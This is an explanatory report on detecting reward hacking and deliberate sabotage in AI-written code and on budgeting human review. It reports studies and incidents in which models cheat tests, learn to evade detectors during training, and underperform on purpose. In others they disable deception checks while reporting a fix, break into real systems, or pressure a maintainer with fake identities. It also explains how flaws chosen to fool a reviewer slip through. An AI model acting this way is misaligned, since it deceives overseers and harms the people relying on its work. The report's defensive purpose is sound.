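The agent had written separate code for the database to join tables, group rows and filter groups. Each part passed its own test without any deliberate cheating, but a query that used all three failed because the parts didn't share information.

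Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, outside the benchmark and under continuous human supervision. The compiler compiled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. Human supervision had not closed this gap, which arose because the developers relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs.

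### SpecBench's overall results

All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden tests. For Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

The largest gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps.

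More capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, probably because the tasks differ. A better model can pass SpecBench's hidden tests by writing better code. ImpossibleBench's tasks can't be solved honestly, and greater ability may help a model find a way to cheat.

Adding visible tests that combined several features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

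When Zhao and colleagues inspected and classified the programs behind their "reward hacking gap", they found few deliberate exploits. Most of the failures came from features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the agent hadn't handled, so the gap isn't a rate of deliberate cheating. The distinction matters a great deal when judging whether an agent is misaligned, though both kinds of failure mean that the visible tests gave developers a false picture of the code.

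The team also tried having agents review their own progress for signs that they were exploiting the benchmark. In an earlier study, described in the paper's appendix, agents optimised programs for graphics processors. Without these reviews, 78.5% of the results improved the visible score but not the real one. Reviews after each jump in the visible score cut that to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, the same review schedule raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%, so self-review is not a dependable safeguard.

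### How well AI detectors find cheating

ImpossibleBench can also test cheating detectors, because any agent that passes an impossible task must have cheated. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in records of the agents' work. On small, self-contained problems, the two models caught 86–89% of the cheating. On tasks from real codebases with many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

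The detectors may have done worse on larger codebases partly because a wrong change is easier to justify there. In one task, an agent had to replace the outdated names of two database settings in the web framework Django. The altered test required the old name to take priority, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this, describing the change as necessary for backward compatibility. Opus 4, acting as the detector, accepted this explanation, although the change contradicted the task.

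The researchers also ran the detectors on work that had passed the original, unaltered tests. When they read some of the flagged cases, most were real cheating. They therefore treat the share of cases flagged as an upper limit on the false alarm rate, which remains unknown.

The results in EvilGenie were better. GPT-5 missed two of about a dozen known cases of cheating and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other solutions. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test, and on problems with sound tests it raised one false alarm. But these were short contest problems, and a dozen cases are too few to rank the best detectors. People reviewed only 27 solutions, chosen mainly because an automated check had flagged them, so nobody knows how much cheating escaped every check.

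*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested a wider range of cheating with TRACE, a benchmark of 517 conversations between users and coding agents, 249 of them without cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The researchers describe the second result as detecting 63% of the cheating, but the figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so the share GPT-5.2 caught could be higher or lower.

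Detectors in TRACE often missed cheating because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. A team should therefore tell its AI reviewer that a developer's approval doesn't rule out cheating. False alarms seem to have been less of a problem. In one analysis, the detectors all wrongly flagged the same honest conversations in only 3.5% of cases, though a single detector could have flagged more.

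Using a second model may not add much over running the first one again. Three of the best models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed about 90% of the time. This is the problem of correlated failure again, although the figures don't show how often the models were wrong together.

According to Deshpande and colleagues, people were good at spotting both mechanical tricks, such as edited tests, and cheating that they had to understand the purpose of the work to recognise. The models did much worse on the second kind. However, the comparison favours people, because human reviewers helped decide the correct answers and the researchers dropped the roughly 19% of samples that those reviewers rejected. The results suggest that people may be better at judging intent, but they don't show how much cheating people would find in a large codebase.

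### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

Undetected cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

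METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
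| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A cheating run counted as a failure might have succeeded if the model had worked honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

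METR doesn't say whether people, an AI detector or both identified the cheating. The method affects even the lowest estimate, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success and any false alarm as failure. Gabor and colleagues cite error rates from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, where detection missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found cheating in 18 of that evaluation's 789 runs. If the error rates apply to those runs, the detector caught 15 of the 18 cases and raised about 35 false alarms, so people would still have had to check its reports.

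METR's account is not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Using a detector's verdict in training

A developer with a good detector might want to penalise the model during training whenever the detector reports cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the detector misses. The second possibility is one reason OpenAI gives for keeping its training checks separate from the reviewer that developers use.

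Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model. When they trained it on coding problems without a detector, it learned to replace the function that tested its code. In other runs, they added penalties from the start, using either an AI judge that read the code or a classifier run on the model's internal activity. In most of these runs, the model still learned to cheat and to evade the detector. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training.

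The pattern of a detector's errors can matter more than their number. In one simulation, a detector was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for running, and lost 3 points if the detector reported it for cheating. Programs that cheated passed the tests but were caught 90% of the time, so they averaged 3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. Honest programs passed about 35% of the time and were wrongly reported 10% of the time, so they averaged more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

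A real detector might also be right 90% of the time but always miss one style of cheating. That style would earn the full 3.5 points, so training would strongly reinforce it once the model used it. In the experiment, the simulated detectors worked at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

More capable AI judges were harder to fool, but switching judges after training may not expose the cheating. When the model learned to fool one judge, three others not used in its training also became much less accurate at judging its code.

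Jiang and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads the internal states of Qwen3-8B as it writes code. In training with strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing honest, correct solutions. One likely reason is that they built the detector from a very large set of the same model's attempts at similar problems. Wong and colleagues also got much better results from a classifier trained on examples of the exact cheating they wanted to stop, though in new runs the model's internal activity still began to shift in ways that weakened the classifier. Both studies used small models, and developers can use this approach only for cheating that somebody has already found.

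Training a detector to recognise failed attempts to cheat also matters. An agent might delete one test and still fail another, and a detector trained only on successful cheating would learn to treat that as acceptable. On problems where agents could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues found that such detectors recognised attempts with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5). Detectors trained on all attempts scored at least 0.96.

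A milder version of the problem could arise without any training. If an author model keeps revising its code until the AI reviewer has no more comments, the reviewer becomes another visible test, and the final code may pass only because the reviewer missed its flaws.

A fall in reported cheating is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see and that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. METR says it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A team that sees fewer reports of cheating should also check whether the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests has shrunk, with new hidden tests that were not used to train the model or revise the code.

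## Detecting deliberate sabotage

An agent that cheats its tests writes faulty code as a by-product of trying to pass them, but an agent that commits sabotage does so on purpose, as with the refund check that works for every account except one. The author model can choose a flaw that its reviewer tends to miss and that looks like a mistake if somebody finds it.

### A flaw chosen for its reviewer

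A reviewer's recall on accidental bugs is an average over easy and hard flaws, but a saboteur can choose to insert only hard ones. The reviewer in the earlier repeated-review example had a 5% chance of missing each of 80 easy flaws and an 80% chance of missing each of 20 hard ones. The table compares the reviewer's average miss rate on all 100 flaws with its miss rate on flaws that an author model picks from the hard group.

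| Reviews | Honest bugs missed | Chosen flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 13% | 64% |
| Three | 10% | 51% |

Three reviews catch about 90% of accidental bugs but only about half of the flaws chosen to evade the reviewer. The author model can evade review this often only if it can predict which flaws the reviewer tends to miss, which a model from another developer might not be able to do. A team that tests its reviewer with seeded flaws should therefore include some chosen specifically to evade that reviewer.

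Sabotage becomes riskier for the saboteur with repetition. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching each deliberate flaw, the chance that ten flaws all get through is about 11%. But catching one exposes the author model only if somebody recognises the flaw as possible sabotage.

### Why code alone doesn't reveal intent

Anthropic describes covert sabotage as a model secretly changing the work instead of refusing the task or raising its concerns. A reviewer can see the change but can't tell from the code whether the model made it knowingly, because an honest mistake can produce exactly the same code.

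In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained some of Anthropic's models to sabotage the company's work, then had another model grade the responses by two standards. When the grader looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it also found such flaws in the work of harmless models. When it counted only clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain, it never flagged a harmless model. But this stricter standard would miss a saboteur whose flaws all looked like mistakes.

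Even openly harmful behaviour can have several explanations. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, but many of these cases came from "overeagerness", meaning that the models took a role too far or pursued a goal too hard. A company would want to prevent both overeagerness and deliberate sabotage, but it would have much more reason to distrust the other work of a model that had committed deliberate sabotage.

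A model's written reasoning can help explain its behaviour, but it isn't a reliable guide to intent. Anthropic learned this after its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In July 2026, the company said the models seemed to have believed that their targets were part of a simulation, based on how regularly they wrote this in their reasoning. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

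Anthropic's researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this reckless behaviour and found no sign that the model had any goal beyond its assigned task, so it wasn't sabotage. But the model's reasoning would have misled an AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the incident. An AI reviewer should therefore assess the code before it reads the author's explanation.

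A team can test a model's explanation for suspicious code by rerunning the task with one detail changed. For example, a model might write a refund check with a faulty exception for one employee's account, then explain the exception as a mistake in handling account numbers. The team could give that account a new number and have the model write the check again several times. If the exception still applies to the same employee each time, a mistake with account numbers is a poor explanation.

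A pattern of flaws across many changes is another clue. Suppose reviewers find flaws in 30 of a model's 500 changes to payments code but in only 10 of its 500 other changes. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, though payments code may be harder to write. The team could give another model the same tasks and compare the results. If only the first model does worse on payments code, the team has more reason to investigate it.

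### Auditing the code and auditing the model

Reviewers can examine each change a model makes, or they can audit the model itself by putting it in many test situations and studying how it behaves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, explains why a company needs both. A model causes harm of this kind only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds:

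chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a model has a 1% chance of attempting to plant a backdoor and a 20% chance of getting it past every check, the chance of harm is 0.2%. Auditing the model helps a company estimate the first probability, and code review lowers the second. This calculation leaves out unintentional mistakes, which code review also has to catch.

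Code review can remove a flaw even if nobody knows why it is there. An audit of the model can use evidence that a single change doesn't contain. Auditors can tempt the model to misbehave, read its reasoning and compare its behaviour in thousands of situations. But a good audit result doesn't show that any particular change is safe, and it may not hold for the next version of the model.

A good audit result also applies only to the situations the auditors tested. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins. It had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the rules.

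### Anthropic's blind audit of five models

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues published a test of whether Anthropic's usual audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. They used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all trained to know about Anthropic's internal work. Three were also trained to commit sabotage, and two were benign.

| Model | Further training | Did the AI agent's report or scores reveal sabotage? |
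|---|---|---|
| Benign 1 | None | Not applicable |
| Benign 2 | Documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude | Not applicable |
| Saboteur 1 | Examples of sabotage in coding and in answers to questions | No |
| Saboteur 2 | Examples of sabotage in coding, plus documents describing a motive | No |
| Saboteur 3 | Examples of extreme sabotage in coding | Yes |

The researchers trained the saboteurs to do things such as delete data, break code and give unhelpful answers. The training used real requests from inside Anthropic, so the audit needed situations realistic enough to trigger the same behaviour. On tests unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs behaved worse than the benign models only on coding tasks in a format similar to their training.

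The audit began with Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations with a model and scores the model's behaviour. It ran with the same settings as in a real audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. It then wrote a summary report on each model and calculated average scores for different kinds of misbehaviour.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the paper who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He read some of the transcripts that Petri had scored as most concerning, and many of the most useful ones had high scores for bizarre behaviour.

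In one transcript, a user asked a model to repair a crashing program that checked AI output for signs of deception and other misbehaviour. The model disabled the checks and reported that the program was fixed. In another, a model refused an unauthorised request but mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its reasoning.

Bowman correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear case of sabotage by either benign model.

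### Why the AI agent missed two saboteurs

Petri had already found the evidence against all three sabotaging models. Its scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But its overall reports on two of these models left this evidence out, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

Averaging thousands of transcripts can hide a few very serious ones. If 2,080 transcripts average 3 out of 10 for misbehaviour and another 20 that contain sabotage score 10, the overall average is only 3.07. In the real audit, all five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which probably hid the signal further. Bowman avoided this problem by starting with the highest-scoring transcripts.

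Treutlein and colleagues say that the AI agent would have succeeded on its own if the benign model had been the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells, which misbehaved much less. The sabotage would then have stood out in the averages. The audit supports having a person read the worst transcripts, but it doesn't show that the reader had to be a person. A second AI agent told to read them might have reached the same conclusion.

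If several AI reviewers examine thousands of code changes, their combined report should include the most suspicious changes in full, along with the averages. One change that disables a security check could be more important than a thousand with untidy code.

### Nothing was concealed

None of the saboteurs had learned to hide its behaviour from an audit. Two of the three had been trained on examples meant to be subtle, but all three sometimes committed sabotage that could not be explained as a mistake. The result so far shows that Anthropic's audit can catch a fairly careless saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose every harmful action looks like an honest mistake. Auditors might have to compare such a model's average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's AI agents had not done effectively.

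A model might also behave well whenever it recognises an audit. Another reason current audits may be easier than future ones is that models still tend to state their misaligned reasoning in plain English, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes.

Rare sabotage is difficult to catch even if the model hides nothing. In an audit of 2,100 test conversations, a model that commits sabotage in one task out of 100 would do so about 21 times. If it does so in one task out of 10,000, the audit has only a 19% chance of containing even one example. Auditors can improve their chances by testing the situations in which sabotage is most likely, if they can predict them.

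### People and AI agents in other audits

Researchers have run several other audits in which they planted a behaviour in a model and asked auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which teams of people investigated a model with an objective related to reward hacking that it had been trained to conceal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave AI agents the same challenge, and also tested an agent on models with ten other planted behaviours.

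In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners had people look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours.

| Audit | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective in one model | Four teams of people | Three teams found it |
| Same hidden objective | One AI agent | Found it in 13% of attempts |
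| Same hidden objective | Many AI agents with pooled findings | Found it in 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | AI agent, with a person reviewing its transcripts | Seven found |
| Two underperforming models among five | Team of people with software tools | Classified one of the five correctly, then two |
| AuditBench | AI agent that could only chat with the model | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
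| AuditBench | Same agent with the best extra tool | Found the behaviour in 58.0% of attempts |

The human teams did better than the AI agents at finding the hidden objective, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison. The AI result may also be too favourable, because Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing its agents. Single agents tended to fixate on an early theory, so pooling the findings of many agents helped.

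The AI agent in AuditBench was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better. However, the scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour and needed only one to be right. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

As in the January audit, the AI agent often had evidence that it didn't use. One AuditBench model wrote code that passed its tests by returning stored answers. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming-contest inputs and outputs, which was a strong clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for stored answers. Some extra tools made the agent perform worse, because it pursued false leads and neglected questions that would have worked.

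The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that becomes misaligned by accident. A tool that works well in one audit may therefore fail in another.

Taylor and colleagues found that people can do very badly too. After 160 hours of combined work, their auditing team had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours, and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The opposing team had given the harmless models odd behaviors to cause false alarms, which is a fair test because real models also behave oddly.

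In that experiment, removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every underperforming model showed its full ability on that test. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

AI auditors do better when misconduct is obvious from the record. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used auditors based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to look for test cheating by research agents. All three reliably caught the obvious cases, and human reviewers agreed with every verdict in the 15 audit reports they checked. When all three audited the same 40 records, there was no evidence of bias towards a model's own family. This is somewhat reassuring about self-attribution bias and collusion, but subtle sabotage would be a harder test.

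None of these comparisons shows whether people or AI agents are generally better at detecting a misaligned model. The January audit was the most successful. An AI agent produced far more evidence than a person could have gathered in two hours, and a person interpreted it. But that audit also had the easiest saboteurs to catch, so this division of work may only partly explain its success.

### What people have caught in real projects

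In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz. A contributor had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding the backdoor. Freund found it before it reached most Linux users.

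Freund found the backdoor while investigating a small oddity in how the software ran, not while reviewing the change. The project's own review had already failed, since the contributor had become one of the people who could approve and release new code. An AI reviewer might have caught the backdoor earlier or missed it too. It would have needed to run the software to notice a delay like the one that alerted Freund.

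AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test that the institute ran 122 times on several models, with internet access on and some of the models' safeguards off. In the most serious case, in July 2026, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused.

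Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions during the test, so AISI's security team discovered the incident through unusual network traffic. The team then used AI tools and human experts to review all the runs. They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent was trying to solve the challenge that AISI had set, not pursuing a secret plan of its own. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test. It warns that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people, not technical barriers, stopped them.

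These two cases suggest that a reviewer should look beyond the code. In the xz case, the useful evidence was a slow login. In the AISI case, the sudden support from unfamiliar accounts would have been a reason for caution even if the code had looked sound. The cases don't show how often people catch sabotage, because backdoors that nobody finds go unreported.

### Ten sabotaged changes in 100,000

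In the earlier example of suspicion scores, precision fell to just under 1% when 10 of 10,000 changes were sabotaged. A much more accurate reviewer would have no better precision if sabotage were ten times as rare. Suppose a company merges 100,000 AI-written changes, 10 of which contain sabotage, and its AI reviewer catches 90% of the sabotage but wrongly reports 1% of the other changes. It would report 9 sabotaged changes and about 1,000 others, so its precision would also be just under 1%. These figures are invented, and a reviewer would probably do worse against flaws chosen to defeat it.

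| | Sabotaged changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as sabotage | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Not reported | 1 | About 98,990 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 reports are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. At half an hour per report, people would spend about 500 hours checking them, or 56 hours for each act of sabotage they caught. Half an hour may be enough to show that the code is wrong, but working out whether a model did it on purpose could take much longer.

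Better recall hardly helps with this problem. A reviewer that caught all 10 sabotaged changes would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half its reports to be correct, a reviewer with 90% recall could wrongly report only about one in 11,000 harmless changes.

A second reviewer could check everything the first one reports. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 8 sabotaged changes and 10 false alarms would remain. But two reviewers often find the same honest mistakes suspicious. If the second reviewer agreed with half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2% of the remaining reports would be correct.

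Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because a change reported as sabotage may contain an accidental bug that the company would want to fix. The 1,000 false alarms are therefore a much bigger problem for a team trying to find out whether it can trust the model that writes its code than for a team that only wants correct code.

The break-ins in Anthropic's security tests were even rarer. To look for more like them, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 380 years to read the 9.2 million.

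AI review made a search of that size possible, but the result depends on the AI reviewer's recall. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small number, and Anthropic can't count the incidents that every search missed. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The later scan could also look for web addresses and other traces of internet access, whereas sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug may leave no trace that a simple scan can detect.

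## Deciding what people still have to check

Many teams can't read all of their AI-written code, just as nobody could read all 9.2 million of Anthropic's suspicious transcripts. They have to choose which changes people read closely, which people only skim, and which they leave to AI reviewers.

### A week's reading budget

Suppose AI models write 1,000 changes a week for a company, and a person needs 40 minutes to read each one properly. Reading them all would take 667 hours, or a full week's work for about 17 people. If the company's AI reviewer comments on 36% of changes, as OpenAI's did on code written by Codex, and people read only those 360, the reading would take 240 hours.

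No person then reads the other 640, but the company can estimate how many of them contain serious flaws by having people read a random sample. Suppose they read 60, which takes another 40 hours, and find nothing serious. If 5% of the unflagged changes had a serious flaw, a sample of 60 would still contain none of them about one time in 20, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5%. That allows for up to 32 seriously flawed changes a week.

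When a sample of *n* unflagged changes contains no flaws, the upper limit on the rate of flaws is roughly 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1%, people would have to read 300 unflagged changes, which would take 200 hours. The company could instead combine five weekly samples of 60, as long as the models, their instructions and the type of work stay the same.

This calculation assumes that readers recognise every serious flaw in the sample. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 10%, or 64 changes. A random sample is also likely to miss a rare problem. If one of the 640 changes contains sabotage, the sample has only a 9% chance of including it. The company should at least draw the sample after the author model has finished, so that the selection can't affect what the model writes.

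Spending the 40 minutes is also far more worthwhile for some changes than for others. Suppose a reader catches half of all flaws. If a change to payments code has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would take 200 hours to put right, reading it saves two hours on average. If a change to the colour of a button has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that would take four hours to put right, reading it saves about seven seconds on average.

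### A repair that stopped the crash and emptied the output

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025) describes a case where a person's knowledge of the code mattered. Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code that one project has copied from another, crashed when a developer ran it, and the developer asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can make a Python program run out of stack space. It rewrote the function and submitted the fix with a detailed explanation.

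The engineer who reviewed the fix had written the original function months earlier and found the explanation plausible. The fix did stop the crash, but Vendetect now produced empty output and its tests failed.

The engineer knew that the function never called itself more than a few times on the inputs it received, so Claude's diagnosis was probably wrong. After restoring the old code and reproducing the crash, the engineer found the cause within minutes. The function had been working correctly, but the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. Macs treat such names as identical by default, which caused an error in Git, the program that Vendetect uses to read a project's history.

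The existing tests were enough to reject the bad repair, so a rule that all tests must pass would have stopped it without a human reader. But they couldn't show what caused the crash. An AI debugger that ran Vendetect on the developer's files might have found the cause too, and models have improved since then. This is also a single case, and the reviewer knew the code unusually well.

Trail of Bits gives another example in which testing alone can't show whether the code is correct. An engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three produced a line that looks the same as the original but behaves differently for very large numbers. Python returns the larger number, whereas C doesn't define what happens when the result is too big to store. Nobody can tell which behaviour the translation should have without knowing what the original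 developer expected.

### What people should keep

People should therefore keep the job of stating what the software is for. For example, only the shop can settle the question of the two $450 refunds. Stating the purpose takes little time compared with reading code. It also improves every later review, because the author model, the tests and the AI reviewers can all use that statement.

People should also be responsible for the threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and how they might try to get it. For the refund feature, the likely attacker is an employee with a valid login, and perhaps a second account. An AI model can draft a threat model from the code, but staff know which accounts exist and which losses the shop could survive.

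Changes where a mistake would do serious harm need a human reader even if the AI reviewer finds nothing. Osmani (2026) proposes in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that a person compare a change with the threat model whenever it affects logins, payments, passwords and other secrets, or input from strangers. He also wants authors to state the purpose of each change, show evidence that it works, identify which parts AI wrote, and name one or two places where a human opinion would help. Naming those places can save reading time, but an AI that wrote the change could use them to steer the reader away from a flaw, so the reader shouldn't look only there.

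A person should also make the final decision to release, because it depends on how much risk the company will accept and somebody has to answer for the result.

The company in the example might have only 200 hours a week for all of this. The table shows one way to spend them, again with invented numbers. It assumes 100 of the 1,000 changes are high-risk and the AI reviewer has commented on 50 of those.

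| Work for people | Changes | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read high-risk changes in full | 100 | 40 minutes | 67 |
| Check the AI reviewer's comments on other changes | 310 | 10 minutes | 52 |
| Read a random sample of the remaining changes in full | 60 | 40 minutes | 40 |
| State intent, update threat models and decide on releases | – | – | 41 |

Nobody reads the other 530 changes. If the sample turns up serious flaws, the company should read more of the changes, improve its AI reviewer or merge fewer changes.

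### Twice as many changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

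| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times the baseline among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

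People did not review less in total. For every 100 pull requests it produced at the start, the same part of the business later produced 310. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold. These figures hold only if all the percentages start from the same months as the count of pull requests.

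The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. also checked whether authors opened more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes, and found no clear difference.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the new code had been breaking constantly, developers would probably have reversed much more of it. But a steady merge rate is very weak evidence of quality, since it would also stay high if reviewers approved everything unread. Reversals, like the rollbacks at Google, miss dormant flaws and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Flat rates can also hide a growing number of failures. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose by about 40% while all pull requests rose by about 80%, so reversals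 fell as a share of pull requests.

The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new codebases, so other companies may get different results. Studies of other projects have mixed findings on how closely people read AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time. The researchers take this as a sign of reduced attention, though the decline also occurred for changes with no trace of AI. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The gap was typically 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

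*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by people with AI help in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five coding agents it covers received more comments on average than changes by people, although developers merged them faster.

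### Do clean AI reviews make people careless?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In code review, a person who sees that the AI found nothing might read the code less carefully, or not at all. Their review would then add little, even if they could have found flaws that the AI missed.

Some of the evidence from He and colleagues fits this worry. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. But reviewers' workload had also doubled, so they may have been short of time rather than too trusting of the AI. The AI reviewer may also have prompted authors to fix the obvious problems first, leaving human reviewers less to comment on.

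Other results from the same company suggest that people did check AI-written code before approving it. After the target took effect, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

These records can't isolate the effect of a clean AI review, because nobody assigned the reviews at random. The CriticGPT experiment with human-AI teams didn't compare readers with and without a clean report either.

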